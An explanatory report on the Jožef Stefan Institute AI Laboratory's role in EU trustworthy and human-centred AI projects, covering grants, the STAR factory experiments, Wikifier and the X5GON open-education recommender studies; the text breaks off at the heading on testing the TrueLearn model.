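# The Jožef Stefan Institute's AI Laboratory in EU research networks on trustworthy and human-centred AI

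## The laboratory, the EU projects and the record of who took part

The Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana is Slovenia's leading research institute for natural science and engineering. It has more than 1,000 scientists, according to the website of ELLIOT, a European project on large AI models that includes the institute. Several of the institute's groups work on artificial intelligence. Since 2017 they have joined a series of research projects through which the European Union hoped to develop its own approach to AI, one that people can trust and that leaves them in charge. These projects included X5GON, on open educational materials; Humane AI, a small preparatory project; AI4EU, which set out to build a shared European website for AI tools; and two large research networks, HumanE AI Net and TAILOR.

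The EU makes its grants to the institute as a whole, so the official records don't show who within it took part in which project. That information has to come from the departments' own lists.

### The institute's AI groups

The AI Laboratory is the Jožef Stefan Institute's Department for Artificial Intelligence, unit E3. Marko Grobelnik and Dunja Mladenić are among its leading figures. Much of the work on the institute's published project list for the laboratory concerns language and text: dictionaries (ELEXIS), legal documents in many languages (MARCELL), news events across languages (Cleopatra) and smells in Europe's cultural heritage (ODEUROPA). Other projects apply AI to factories, city water systems, freight, finance and network security. The laboratory also manages two sets of awards for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, one of them for "nowcasting", or estimating a figure before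 the official statistic comes out.

The Department of Knowledge Technologies is a separate group with its own website and projects. ELLIOT's site describes it as developing AI methods and applying them in medicine, biology, agronomy, ecology and the humanities. Sašo Džeroski is the contact for many of its EU projects. The two departments have long been connected, though. Mladenić is listed in *EU Projects*, the Department of Knowledge Technologies' project list, as a contact for ENVISION, an environmental project that ran from 2010 to 2012.

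Other bodies at the institute add to the confusion. The Department of Intelligent Systems also does AI research, mostly on health, according to its b2match profile, *Jozef Stefan Institute, Department of Intelligent Systems*. The Centre for Knowledge Transfer in Information Technologies (CT3) joins European projects in its own name. The institute also hosts the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), which works under the auspices of UNESCO and has its own project list.

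### How an EU research project works

Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, paid for all five projects. Its successor, Horizon Europe, covers 2021 to 2027. In both programmes, a project starts when the European Commission publishes a call for proposals on a topic. Universities, institutes and companies form a consortium, and one of them, the coordinator, submits the proposal and later manages the project. If the Commission picks the proposal, the partners sign a grant agreement that fixes the tasks, the budget and the end date, and each partner gets a share of the money.

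In return, the consortium must give the Commission deliverables, which can be reports, software or data. Opendata, web and dolomites' *X5gon*, a copy of official project data on a private website, includes a dozen X5GON deliverables, among them a project handbook, a data management plan and an early prototype of a recommendation engine.

The five projects were funded through three types of grant. X5GON was an "innovation action", which is meant to bring technology close to use. Humane AI was a "coordination and support action", which pays for planning and networking more than for research. The other three were "research and innovation actions".

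### What the projects meant by trustworthy and human-centred

Since 2019, the EU has used "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. CORDIS, the Commission's public database of the projects it funds, uses the same three adjectives to present TAILOR in *Paving the way for AI we can trust*. CLAIRE, a European association for AI research, divides TAILOR's subject into more specific topics: explainability, safety, fairness, liability, reproducibility, privacy and sustainability. According to TAILOR's proposal, in CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable*, machine learning will not produce trustworthy systems on its own, and researchers have to combine it with optimisation and reasoning.

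Human-centred AI is AI designed to extend people's abilities and respect their autonomy instead of replacing them. CORDIS's *Europe's humane vision for artificial intelligence*, the record of the Humane AI project, describes AI that "extends rather than replaces human intelligence". Paul Lukowicz, who coordinated HumanE AI Net, says in *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*, CORDIS's Polish-language summary of the network's results, that the technology should serve as a kind of exoskeleton for thinking.

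The labels "trustworthy" and "human-centred" overlap a good deal. HumanE AI Net named "robust, trustworthy AI" as its core challenge, and TAILOR's description includes the phrase "human-centred trustworthy AI". In practice, HumanE AI Net brought specialists in human-computer interaction, cognitive science and the social sciences into the research, while TAILOR concentrated on the technical foundations.

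Both were networks of excellence centres, which link many research groups around a shared agenda, whereas an ordinary consortium usually builds one thing. The Commission chose them under a 2020 call coded ICT-48, a code that Linköping University's *TAILOR* uses to describe the project. Umeå University, a HumanE AI Net partner, reported that the Commission had selected four networks and one coordinating action to share €50 million. TAILOR's progress report on CORDIS lists the networks as AI4Media, ELISE, HumanE AI Net and TAILOR, and the coordinating consortium as VISION. The two networks that included the Jožef Stefan Institute received almost half of the money.

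### Dates, sizes and money

| Project | Dates | Coordinator | Partners, with coordinator | EU grant | Institute's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X5GON | 1 September 2017 to 31 August 2020 | University College London | 8 | €2,995,145 | €500,094 |
| AI4EU | 1 January 2019 to 31 December 2021 | Thales (France) | about 80 | €20 million | no figure |
| Humane AI | 1 March 2019 to 30 April 2020 | DFKI (Germany) | 35 | €999,250 | €7,500 |
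| HumanE AI Net | 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024 | DFKI (Germany) | 53 | €11,996,875 | no figure |
| TAILOR | 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024 | Linköping University (Sweden) | 54 | €12,000,000 | no figure |

X5GON was the smallest consortium. The institute received €500,093.75, according to CORDIS, which was a sixth of the grant and second only to University College London's €762,207.50. Slovenian partners, which also included the national postal company and the education ministry, received a third of the grant in total. The partners held their kick-off meeting in Ljubljana on 20 and 21 September 2017, as reported by MLLP (2017), a research group in Valencia that took part.

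The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) led Humane AI, and says that the Commission chose the project from 33 applications for a one-year grant to draw up a research agenda. Research.fi's *Toward AI Systems That Augment and Empower Humans by Understanding Us* lists €208,750 for DFKI and €7,500 for the Jožef Stefan Institute. Nine other partners also received €7,500, which was the smallest share. That pays for some travel and perhaps a few weeks of one person's work. The project mattered to the institute mainly because it led to HumanE AI Net, in which the institute remained a partner.

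An average can't reliably fill the gaps in the last column. HumanE AI Net's grant averages about €226,000 per partner, but shares varied widely. INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, reports €110,000 for itself in its *HumanE AI Network*, less than half the average. The Slovenian share could be well above or below the average.

Three of the five projects ran past their original end dates, so sources disagree about when they finished. For Humane AI, the Jožef Stefan Institute's *HUMANE AI* gives the planned end date, 29 February 2020, while INESC TEC's *Toward AI Systems That Augment and Empower Humans by Understanding Us* gives the actual one, two months later. TAILOR was planned to last 36 months, to 31 August 2023, according to the University of Bologna, and the Jožef Stefan Institute's *TAILOR* still lists that date. The University of Oxford's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* lists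 the later end date, 31 August 2024. HumanE AI Net closed after four years, although its launch announcement, DFKI's *HumanE-AI-Net* (2020), described the funding as "initially for three years".

HumanE AI Net does not seem to have received extra money for its extra year. DFKI announced €12 million in 2020, and the closing figure on CORDIS is €11,996,875. The pandemic is a plausible reason for the delays. TAILOR's partners held no physical project meetings in its first 18 months.

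HumanE AI Net is sometimes listed with 53 partners and sometimes with 59 participants. Both numbers are right, but they count different things. DFKI's *HumanE-AI-Net* lists the 53 organisations in the consortium, with the Jožef Stefan Institute as number 25. CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* counts 52 of these, leaving out the coordinator, and adds six "linked third parties" and one further body in London. A linked third party is an organisation with legal ties to a partner that does some of the work without having signed the grant agreement. CORDIS also keeps partners on the list after they leave. The entries for the Knowledge 4 All Foundation in Redhill and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona carry the note "Participation ended".

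Participant counts also differ for the other large projects. For AI4EU, the launch reports in EUbusiness and EU Reporter's *#ArtificialIntelligence* gave 79 partners. The proposal text in CORDIS's *Boosting Europe’s artificial intelligence capacity* gives 80, but the list below it has 90 participants besides the coordinator. TAILOR had 54 partners, or 58 participants besides the coordinator on CORDIS. It also let around 100 other laboratories join its network without being partners, so it could count 150 labs in all. The Jožef Stefan Institute was one of the 54 partners.

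### Which department took part

CORDIS lists the Slovenian partner in each of these projects only as the institute. Slovenia's national research database, SICRIS, is no more specific. Its entries *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* (TAILOR), *A European AI On Demand Platform and Ecosystem*, *HumanE AI Network* and *X5gon* each list only one organisation, the Jožef Stefan Institute (number 0106).

The departments' own lists do separate them:

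- The AI Laboratory lists HumanE AI Net and AI4EU.
- The Department of Knowledge Technologies lists TAILOR, with Sašo Džeroski and Dragi Kocev as contacts, and also AI4EU, with Džeroski.
- CT3, the knowledge transfer centre, lists Humane AI and X5GON.

The claim that the AI Laboratory took part in TAILOR needs qualifying. The Jožef Stefan Institute took part, and the evidence suggests that it did so through its Department of Knowledge Technologies. One of the laboratory's lists has 15 Horizon 2020 projects, including HumanE AI Net, which began on the same day as TAILOR, but it does not include TAILOR. If the two departments had shared the project, it would probably appear on both their lists, as AI4EU and the dictionary project ELEXIS do. Someone from the laboratory may still have contributed to TAILOR, but the project's results should not be credited to the laboratory without further evidence,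 such as an author's affiliation on a paper.

The CT3 entries are weaker evidence because CT3's projects overlap with the laboratory's. The Jožef Stefan Institute publishes news of AI4Gov, a later project, on CT3's website, and the laboratory also lists that project. IRCAI likewise lists HumanE AI Net and several of the laboratory's newer projects. The X5GON entry on the institute's CT3 page therefore does not show who did the research, and the names on the project's papers are better evidence.

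People also keep these lists by hand and make mistakes with dates. On the Knowledge Technologies list, one project from 2013 ends the day before it begins, and the dates for ELEXIS do not match the laboratory's. The lists are still good evidence of membership.

Even a perfect list would give limited information about the institute's role. Project records show that the institute belonged to a consortium, for how long and, for X5GON and Humane AI, for how much money, but they contain almost nothing about the work. A partner in a consortium of 53 would have the same entry whether it led a line of research or attended a few meetings.

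### Later projects

Both departments have kept joining EU projects on related themes, now under Horizon Europe.

| Project | Subject | Department | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI4Gov | Trusted AI for transparent public governance | AI Laboratory | 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2025 |
| TWON | A digital twin of online social networks | AI Laboratory | 1 April 2023 to 31 March 2026 |
| ELIAS | AI and sustainability | Both | 1 September 2023 to 31 August 2027 |
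| HumAIne | Decisions made jointly by people and AI | AI Laboratory | 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2026 |
| RAIDO | Reliable AI and data optimisation | AI Laboratory | 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2027 |
| ELLIOT | Open foundation models for many kinds of data | Knowledge Technologies | 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2029 |

ELIAS is the closest successor to the networks of 2020. It builds on ELLIS, a European network of machine learning laboratories. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *ELIAS* describes planned research on how AI affects individuals and society and on reducing AI's computing costs. HumAIne is a more ordinary consortium. IRCAI's *Transforming Industries with Human-AI Collaboration* lists 17 partners from 12 countries, led by the company GFT Italia. The project aims to build a software platform for decision-making in several industries.

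ELLIOT is unusual in having a description of the institute's role. The institute leads the project's community building, which covers researcher exchanges, events and links to ELLIS and other projects. It also contributes to research on fine-tuning the models, reducing their biases and explaining their behaviour. The contact is Senja Pollak of the Department of Knowledge Technologies.

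## Research and prototypes on trustworthy and human-centred AI

The Jožef Stefan Institute's best-documented technical work on human-centred AI came from STAR, a Horizon 2020 project on AI in factories, rather than from the large networks. Information on how HumanE AI Net, TAILOR and AI4EU worked is fairly easy to find, but the contributions of the institute's researchers are much harder to identify.

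### Microprojects in HumanE AI Net

HumanE AI Net's partners did their research in microprojects, in which two or more partners worked together, typically for one to four months, to produce something others could use, such as a paper, data set, demonstration or tutorial. They could bring in outside researchers, and the network encouraged them to include related work they were already doing. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an early progress report, the partners started nearly 70 microprojects in about the first 18 months, which led to 82 publications. That's a lot for 18 months, but the partners might have done some of this work anyway.

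In one microproject, researchers at the Spanish company Telefónica wanted to measure street-level air pollution without relying on expensive roadside sensors. Together with the city of Madrid, they built a prototype that combined anonymised mobile phone data on people's movements with readings from sensors on moving vehicles. They added data on traffic, vegetation, weather and the local population. The project's entry on AIoD, the AI-on-demand platform that AI4EU started, names Telefónica and the researcher, Richard Benjamins.

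The platform calls such an entry a "research bundle". AIoD's *Publishing your results as a Research Bundle* asks researchers to collect the code, data and tutorials that a small project has produced, and to leave out plans. A bundle is therefore much better evidence of who did what than a list of partners. It's also better than the network's formal deliverables, some of which pool the results of many microprojects. For example, one deliverable in CORDIS's *Project Results* covers a year of work on societal, ethical and responsible AI.

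The general accounts of the network don't link the Jožef Stefan Institute to any particular microproject. CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration* highlights work on pancreatic surgery, air quality, disinformation and help for migrants with paperwork, but doesn't mention the institute. Neither does the platform's HumanE AI Net page. The institute probably took part in some microprojects, since the large majority of partners did, but these accounts don't show which ones or what came of them.

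IRCAI, the UNESCO centre at the institute, has a page about HumanE AI Net. It describes "our role in the project" as being to "facilitate the development of a European brand of trustworthy and ethical AI", which could describe any of the partners. In answer to a question about data, the page describes a different project, CyberSANE, and its tool for collecting material from the dark web. Somebody seems to have reused an old page without replacing all the text.

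In the network's early work, the partners broadened their definition of trustworthy AI to require that people feel they understand a system and are comfortable trusting it, not just that it meets a technical specification. This idea is useful for judging the institute's experiments elsewhere, but people can feel comfortable with a system that is wrong. A good experiment would therefore have to measure both how people feel about a system and whether they make better decisions with it.

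### TAILOR's case for combining methods

TAILOR's thesis is that machine learning needs to be combined with reasoning and optimisation because the three methods have different strengths. Learning is good at finding patterns in data, but it offers few guarantees about cases that differ from its training data. Reasoning here means drawing conclusions from explicit facts and rules, so a person can check each step. Optimisation searches for the best option that satisfies stated constraints.

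A hospital could schedule its operations with software that combines a learned model, a set of rules and an optimiser. The model would predict how long each operation will take, the rules would exclude any schedule that leaves a surgeon without an anaesthetist, and the optimiser would then choose the schedule with the shortest waiting times. If something goes wrong, the hospital can check whether the prediction was off or a rule was missing, which is hard to do when a single neural network produces the whole schedule. However, somebody has to write the rules, and a schedule that obeys all of them will still fail if the predicted times are badly wrong.

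The Department of Knowledge Technologies' project list gives no results for TAILOR, so it doesn't connect any particular study to the network. A paper by Džeroski and Kocev, the department's TAILOR contacts, wouldn't establish a connection by itself, because it could belong to another of their projects. The best evidence would be a paper that acknowledges TAILOR's grant, number 952215. Without one, it isn't possible to say which part of TAILOR's thesis the department worked on, or whether it tested the thesis.

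### AI4EU and the AI-on-demand platform

The AI Laboratory's entry for AI4EU in the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Pregled trenutno tekočih projektov* (an overview of current projects) gives only a title and a grant number. The Department of Knowledge Technologies' entry adds only the dates and a contact. Neither department describes what it delivered or how the two divided the work.

After AI4EU ended, a new project, AI4Europe, took over the platform's development from July 2022 to December 2025. ZRC SAZU, the research centre of the Slovenian Academy of Sciences and Arts, describes AI4Europe's mission as developing the platform's technology and building a community of researchers around it. CORDIS's *An AI On-Demand Platform to Support Research Excellence in Europe* includes plans to link the platform to cloud services, supercomputers, local devices and 5G networks, so that researchers could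 run the tools they found on the platform.

Slovenia's part in the platform passed from the Jožef Stefan Institute to ZRC SAZU, which SICRIS's *An AI On-Demand Platform to Support Research Excellence in Europe* lists as the only Slovenian organisation in AI4Europe. ZRC SAZU's three researchers on the project were all archaeologists, led by Edisa Lozić. The Jožef Stefan Institute's membership of AI4EU therefore does not show that it contributed to the platform's later development.

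Another project, DeployAI, has been preparing the platform for companies and public bodies. The platform was still active in spring 2026, when AIoD's *What's happening in AI?* advertised a hackathon in Amsterdam and called the platform a "key pillar" of the AI Continent plan, the European Commission's programme for expanding AI in Europe. This is the platform's own publicity and doesn't show how many researchers use the tools. Maintenance also looks uneven. The HumanE AI Net page still links to the microproject results, but it still gives the network's end date as August 2023, a year too early.

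### STAR's design for factories

STAR's full title was "Safe and Trusted Human Centric Artificial Intelligence in Future Manufacturing Lines". *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues, 2022) sets out a design for AI systems that work alongside people in factories. It draws on STAR and FACTLOG, another EU project. Six of the 20 authors worked at the Jožef Stefan Institute, including the lead author, Jože Rožanec, and Dunja Mladenić. Three of the six also listed Qlector, a company in Ljubljana, as an affiliation.

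The article names the institute but no department. Mladenić and Grobelnik's *Data Mining and Data Warehouses* (2025), a volume of conference proceedings, lists Mladenić under the Department for Artificial Intelligence, which is the AI Laboratory. It's reasonable to credit the laboratory with the institute's share of the work, although the volume is three years newer than the article and doesn't show where each co-author worked in 2022.

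Rožanec and colleagues wanted the system to be safe, trustworthy and human-centred. By trustworthy they meant that it should perform as expected even during unusual events such as cyberattacks, and that people should be able to understand how it works. Their design divides the job among several pieces of software:

1. A forecasting module makes a prediction, such as how many parts customers will order or whether a product has a defect.
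2. An explanation module shows the user what lies behind the prediction, in terms that suit the user's job and without exposing confidential information.
3. A decision-making module suggests what the user could do next.
4. An active learning module selects the cases that would teach the model most and asks a person to label them.
5. A feedback module collects the person's answers and opinions. Even a lack of response can count as feedback.

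Other modules generate artificial data and predict workers' movements, so that a mobile robot can slow down or stop. Security measures cover the whole system.

Active learning is useful when examples are plentiful but expert time is scarce. A factory can photograph thousands of products a day, but someone still has to label which ones are defective. With active learning, the software selects a small number of photographs for that person to label, rather than picking them at random. It might choose cases where the model's predictions are uncertain, cases that resemble many others, or cases that differ from one another so that the selection covers the whole range.

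#### Inspecting shavers

The clearest test of these ideas used photographs from Philips of the company's logo on its shavers. Some logos were fine, some had a double print and some had gaps. Defects were rare. As a factory reduces defects, the model has fewer bad examples to learn from, and human inspectors, who see almost nothing but good products, may be more likely to stop paying attention.

The researchers used ResNet-18, an existing image-recognition network, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers. They then trained a smaller neural network to classify the photographs using the most informative numbers. They repeatedly trained it on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest. Its average score was 0.9792, where 1 means perfect separation of good and defective products and 0.5 is no better than chance. A model that updated itself with each new photograph scored at least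 0.16 lower, so the researchers preferred the first model, even though it must be retrained before a worker's corrections can improve it.

Active learning made the models slightly less accurate, but they kept improving as people labelled more examples. Artificial images of defects made the classification nearly perfect. The researchers also mixed in artificial images to keep people alert while they checked photographs. All these figures are from 2022 and are a poor guide to what image models can do now, though the experiments with people are less dated.

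The researchers built an application that simulated manual inspection. Participants saw each product next to a correctly printed one, with a hint about where a defect might be. Some hints came from Grad-CAM, an explanation method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's answer. Others came from DRAEM, which learns what good products look like and highlights anything unusual. The simplest hint was the most similar labelled photograph, shown with its label.

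The similar photograph worked best. Participants took 30% longer over each label, but their precision (the share of products marked as defective that really are defective) tripled. Their F1 score, which combines precision with the share of defects found, doubled, and the number of missed defects fell by more than 80%.

Precision can't exceed 100%, so if it tripled, it can't have started much above 33%. On the usual definition of precision, at least two in three of the products that participants originally marked as defective were fine. They evidently found the task hard, and an experienced inspector might have gained less from the hints.

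People did better with an example to compare than with Grad-CAM, which shows what influenced a model. Researchers often mean this kind of information when they talk about explainable AI, but an explanation can be faithful to the model without being much help to the person making the decision.

The article doesn't report what happened when the similar photograph had the wrong label. This matters because human inspectors are supposed to catch the system's mistakes, and a person who just copies the suggested label won't catch any. The experiment also had only a few participants, who did long sessions in a simulation. It can't show whether workers who use such hints every day for a year would get better at spotting defects or stop looking carefully. The researchers planned to study fatigue later, so that the system could suggest a break or a different task.

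#### Forecasting demand for car parts

The researchers also tested parts of the design on sales data from a European manufacturer that supplies the car industry. For products with fairly regular demand, they got the best results by training one model on many products at once. Products ordered only occasionally needed a two-part method, which was more than 30% more precise than the best existing approaches at predicting whether there would be any demand.

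Planners remain responsible for their decisions whatever the forecast, so they need a way to judge it. The researchers used a simpler model to estimate which factors most influenced a particular forecast. They translated those factors into broader concepts using an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things in a field and how they relate. This made the explanation easier to read and hid sensitive details of the model. They also added news about events that might have affected past demand and suggested other data sets that could improve the forecasts.

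In the worst cases, precision was 0.95 for the news events, 0.71 for the keywords from the news and 0.56 for the data sets, so nearly half of the suggested data sets could be irrelevant. Precision measures only whether the system displayed suitable material, not whether planners understood the forecast better or ordered the right number of parts.

A prototype also recommended actions to planners by screen or by voice, although the voice control was not yet ready for a noisy factory. If none of the options suited them, planners could add their own, which the software stored for later use. The prototype thus combined learned forecasts with explicit knowledge that people could inspect and correct, a modest example of the approach TAILOR argued for.

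Rožanec and colleagues describe the design as feasible based on three real-world use cases. One of these, on predicting workers' movements, was set in a test factory belonging to DFKI, so it isn't evidence of the Slovenian researchers' work. More importantly, the teams built the components separately and didn't put them into production. The experiments support individual parts of the design, especially the inspection hints, but nobody had yet tested whether the parts would work together. The design also didn't cover everything the EU means by trustworthy. For example, the article discusses data protection law but leaves compliance to whoever builds the system.

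### Active learning in HumAIne

The AI Laboratory returned to active learning in HumAIne, its later project on joint decisions by people and AI. This time the documents name the department, unit E3. According to IRCAI, its role with E3 in the project is to develop ontologies for active learning and lead the work on an active-learning prototype. An ontology could help such a system describe what is uncertain in terms that a worker recognises, much as the ontology in the demand forecasting experiments translated a model's inputs into familiar concepts.

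HumAIne has a broader scope than STAR. Its partners plan to try their platform in manufacturing, cities, energy grids, finance and healthcare. Besides active learning and explanations, the platform includes neuro-symbolic learning, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, and swarm learning, in which several sites train a model together without pooling their data.

The project's deliverables on CORDIS include an active learning platform with its models and a first version of the user interfaces. The platform's description covers the software, the data it uses and how to adapt it to different requirements. It doesn't include any measure of how well people worked with the platform, so a comparison with the results from the shaver experiment isn't possible.

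CORDIS's *A future where human-AI collaboration takes centre stage* states the aim of creating systems that outperform both AI and people working alone. That is a harder test than STAR's, which compared people given different kinds of hints. A HumAIne pilot would need to give the same task to people, the AI and the two together. It would also need to run long enough to show whether people still correct the AI once they are used to it.

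## The X5GON open-education network and how learners used it

X5GON tried to join many separate collections of free teaching material into one network. Open educational resources (OERs) are teaching or learning materials in the public domain or under an open licence, such as recorded lectures, slides and textbooks. Universities and other providers publish them on their own websites, which differ in subject, level, language and format. A student who needs a video for one course and lecture notes for another may have to search several sites. Pérez-Ortiz, Novak and colleagues (2020) point out in *An AI-based Learning Companion Promoting Lifelong Learning Opportunities for All* that quality also varies and that some languages have far more material than others.

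X5GON's full title lists five boundaries to cross: those between media formats, cultures, languages, subjects and websites. The AI Laboratory's part in the project is much better documented than its part in HumanE AI Net or AI4EU, because its researchers published papers on both the software and its users.

### Who built what

Researchers at University College London (UCL), which coordinated the project, developed X5Learn, a website for finding and watching materials, and TrueLearn, a method of estimating what a learner knows. The Universitat Politècnica de València contributed speech recognition and machine translation, according to MLLP, and its video collection was one of the main pilots.

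The AI Laboratory supplied Wikifier, the software that identifies the topics a text covers. Its developers, Brank, Leban and Grobelnik, all give the laboratory as their affiliation in *Annotating Documents with Relevant Wikipedia Concepts*. Novak, Urbančič and Jenko (2018) describe the recommendation engine and the software that prepares materials for it in *Preparing multi-modal data for natural language processing*. They give only the institute as their affiliation, but VideoLectures.NET lists Novak under the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for his talk on the same work.

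CT3, the knowledge transfer centre, also lists X5GON, but the news on its project page is about a UNESCO prize shortlist and a hackathon, not research.

The laboratory's researchers used lectures and viewing data from VideoLectures.NET, the free lecture site that supplied much of X5GON's material, but the site is not the laboratory's own product. The World Summit Award's *Videolectures.Net* lists the Center for Knowledge Transfer as its producer in 2009, and Culture.si's *VideoLectures.Net* lists the same centre as its manager. IRCAI, the UNESCO centre at the institute, now operates the site.

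### One lecture's path through the system

Novak and colleagues illustrate their recommendations with "Is Deep Learning the New 42?", a lecture on VideoLectures.NET. The software first collects such a lecture's title, web address, format, language and provider, and puts them into a standard form. In 2018, it did this for four sites: VideoLectures.NET, MIT OpenCourseWare and the universities of Bologna and Nantes.

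Next, a service called transLectures transcribes the lecture and can translate the transcript. At the time, it handled English, Spanish, German and Slovene. Transcripts contain mistakes. An earlier speech recognition system from the Valencia group had a word error rate of 13.3% on an English test. Written documents don't need transcribing, but the software that extracts their text garbles equations.

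Wikifier then links the text to Wikipedia articles on the topics it covers, a process known as wikification. The software splits long texts into chunks of up to 10,000 characters and tries to end each chunk at the end of a sentence. For each topic, Wikifier reports a cosine similarity, which measures how closely the chunk's wording resembles that of the Wikipedia article. The software averages these scores over the whole lecture, weighting them by chunk length. For example, if a 16,000-character transcript has a 10,000-character chunk that scores 0.3 for "machine learning" and a 6,000-character chunk that scores 0.5, the lecture's overall score for the topic is (10,000/16,000) × 0.3 + (6,000/16,000) × 0.5 = 0.375.

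The lecture and its topic scores go into a database, which had about 90,000 items in 2018. These covered 103 languages, but only eight had more than 100 items.

The engine recommends the items whose topic scores are most similar to the lecture's. Because it compares topics instead of words, an English video can match an Italian document. The list for the deep learning lecture included items in other languages and formats and from other sites. Typed searches worked less well because the engine matched their words directly and couldn't match them across languages. Site owners could embed the list of recommendations in their own pages.

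### How Wikifier chooses topics

The word "Tesla" can refer to an inventor, a car manufacturer, a unit in physics or a rock band. Wikifier uses the links within Wikipedia to choose between them. If, say, 60% of links with the text "Tesla" lead to the article on the car manufacturer, Wikifier gives the connection between the word and that article a weight of 0.6. It also connects articles to each other if many of the same Wikipedia pages link to both, since they are probably about related subjects.

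Wikifier then runs PageRank, which scores items by the links that lead to them. Each phrase in the text passes points to the articles it might refer to, and each article passes points to related articles. After several rounds, most of the points end up in a group of articles that fit both the text and one another. In a text about batteries and motorways, the car manufacturer would gain points from other articles about cars, and the rock band would not. Wikifier picks the highest-scoring article for each phrase and drops those with very low scores. It ignores phrases with too many possible meanings.

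Brank and colleagues compared Wikifier with five other systems on 1,393 news articles that people had annotated by hand. They scored each system by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's topics that are correct) and recall (the share of correct topics that it finds). Wikifier scored 0.593, behind AIDA at 0.723 but ahead of the other four, which scored 0.476 or lower. The test data came from AIDA's developers and covered only named entities, such as people and companies. Lectures are often about abstract concepts, so the results are only a rough guide to how well Wikifier works on lectures.

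The systems also agreed very little with one another. Brank and colleagues thought this was partly because people have different ideas about which topics are relevant to a text. Wikifier's method also works poorly in languages with a small Wikipedia. It supported 134 languages, but only about 60 of them had a Wikipedia with at least 100,000 pages.

### What users clicked on

The laboratory's first study of real users, *Preferences of Users on Cross-Site OER Recommendations* (Sunar, Novak and colleagues, 2019), analysed 233,221 clicks on recommendation lists embedded in VideoLectures.NET and Valencia's site. Visitors to VideoLectures.NET chose another item on that site in 76% of cases, an item from Bologna in 14%, from Valencia in 6% and from MIT in about 4%. Only 118 clicks started on Valencia's site, so the findings are almost entirely about VideoLectures.NET's visitors.

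Sunar and colleagues concluded that users preferred to stay on the same site, but the lists mostly offered items from the site the user was already on. If three quarters of the items came from VideoLectures.NET, people who clicked at random would stay there about three quarters of the time. To establish a preference, the researchers would have needed to compare the clicks with what each list offered. A preference is still plausible, because Sunar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some online learners avoided outside materials so as not to divide their effort among too many things.

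The lists usually had around 20 items, with the most similar at the top. The average position of the chosen item was 8.89. Assuming six items were visible at once, 38% of clicks went to those six and 62% to items people had to scroll down to see. If people had ignored the order, the average position in a list of 20 would have been 10.5, and 30% of clicks would have gone to the first six. The ranking therefore seems to have made only a small difference. The first item could still have received more clicks than any other, because 8.89 is only an average.

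The researchers concluded that recommending similar content wasn't enough and that the engine should also consider the individual user. That seems right, since someone who has just watched an introduction to deep learning may not want another one.

The second study, Sunar, Novak and Mladenić's *Users' Learning Pathways on Cross-site Open Educational Resources* (2020), looked at page visits, whether or not users had followed a recommendation. It covered 213,674 transitions by 110,778 users, fewer than two per user. The data came from VideoLectures.NET, the universities of Valencia, Nantes and Osnabrück, and eUčbeniki, a Slovenian site for digital textbooks.

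The researchers divided each user's activity into sessions, starting a new one whenever more than two hours passed between visits. They chose two hours because some videos were over an hour long. They grouped the sessions by how many materials people opened and how often they clicked, using k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters. Five clusters seemed enough, since adding more explained little further variation.

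| Cluster | Sites with most of the transitions | Single-page visits | Sites represented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | VideoLectures.NET 75%, Valencia 16% | 32.6% | 5 |
| 2 | VideoLectures.NET 53%, eUčbeniki 30% | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | eUčbeniki 77%, VideoLectures.NET 21% | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | eUčbeniki 97% | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | eUčbeniki 83% | 0 | 2 |

Sunar and colleagues concluded that most users stayed only briefly, and that a site's design affected how people used it. On eUčbeniki, each page teaches one small thing, such as multiplying one-digit numbers, and leads to the next. A pupil can click through dozens of pages in one sitting, while a VideoLectures.NET user may need only one click to watch a whole lecture.

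"Briefly" is hard to interpret because the system recorded when people opened a page but not when they closed it. The data show that many people opened few pages, but someone who watched a 90-minute lecture to the end and someone who left after ten seconds would both count as a single-page visit.

Click logs also can't show whether anyone learned anything. A session could be long because the student was absorbed in the subject or couldn't find the right page, and short because the student found the answer at once or the phone rang, an example the researchers give. Measuring learning would require something like a test before and after, preferably with another group who studied without the recommendations, and neither study did this.

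### TrueLearn's model of what a learner knows

Researchers at UCL were working on the more personal recommendations that the laboratory had called for in its studies. *TrueLearn* (Bulathwela, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2019) used Wikifier and viewing data from VideoLectures.NET to predict whether a person would keep watching. All four authors were at UCL, so the laboratory contributed Wikifier rather than the model.

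They divided lecture transcripts into fragments of about 5,000 characters, or roughly five minutes of speech, and ranked each fragment's topics with this formula:

Topic score = 0.4 × PageRank + 0.6 × cosine similarity

PageRank alone was sensitive to transcript errors, while cosine similarity alone favoured very general topics such as "Science" and "Time". The researchers tried different weights and found 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. In the main test, they kept the five highest-ranked topics.

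After the ranking, cosine similarity alone represented how deeply the fragment covered each topic. This is a crude measure, because a beginner's lecture may share a lot of vocabulary with the topic's Wikipedia article without covering it in much depth.

TrueLearn's main idea is that people lose interest in material that is either too hard or too easy. The model predicts that a learner will engage with a fragment when:

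|learner's knowledge − fragment's depth| ≤ ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest gap between a learner's knowledge and a fragment's depth at which the model predicts engagement. If a learner's knowledge is 1.2 and ε is 0.3, the model predicts engagement with a fragment of depth 1.0, which is 0.2 away. A fragment of depth 0.6 is too easy because it is 0.6 away, and one of depth 1.6 is too hard because it is 0.4 away.

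The full model adds up knowledge and depth over all the fragment's topics. It treats the learner's knowledge as uncertain, so it produces a probability instead of a yes or no. After each fragment, it updates its estimate of that knowledge according to whether the person watched at least 75% of the fragment. The margin ε depends on how often the person has engaged before. With five topics and the settings used in the tests, someone who engaged with half of all fragments would have a margin of about 0.75, while someone who engaged with about a fifth would have a margin of about 0.3.

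#### Testing the model

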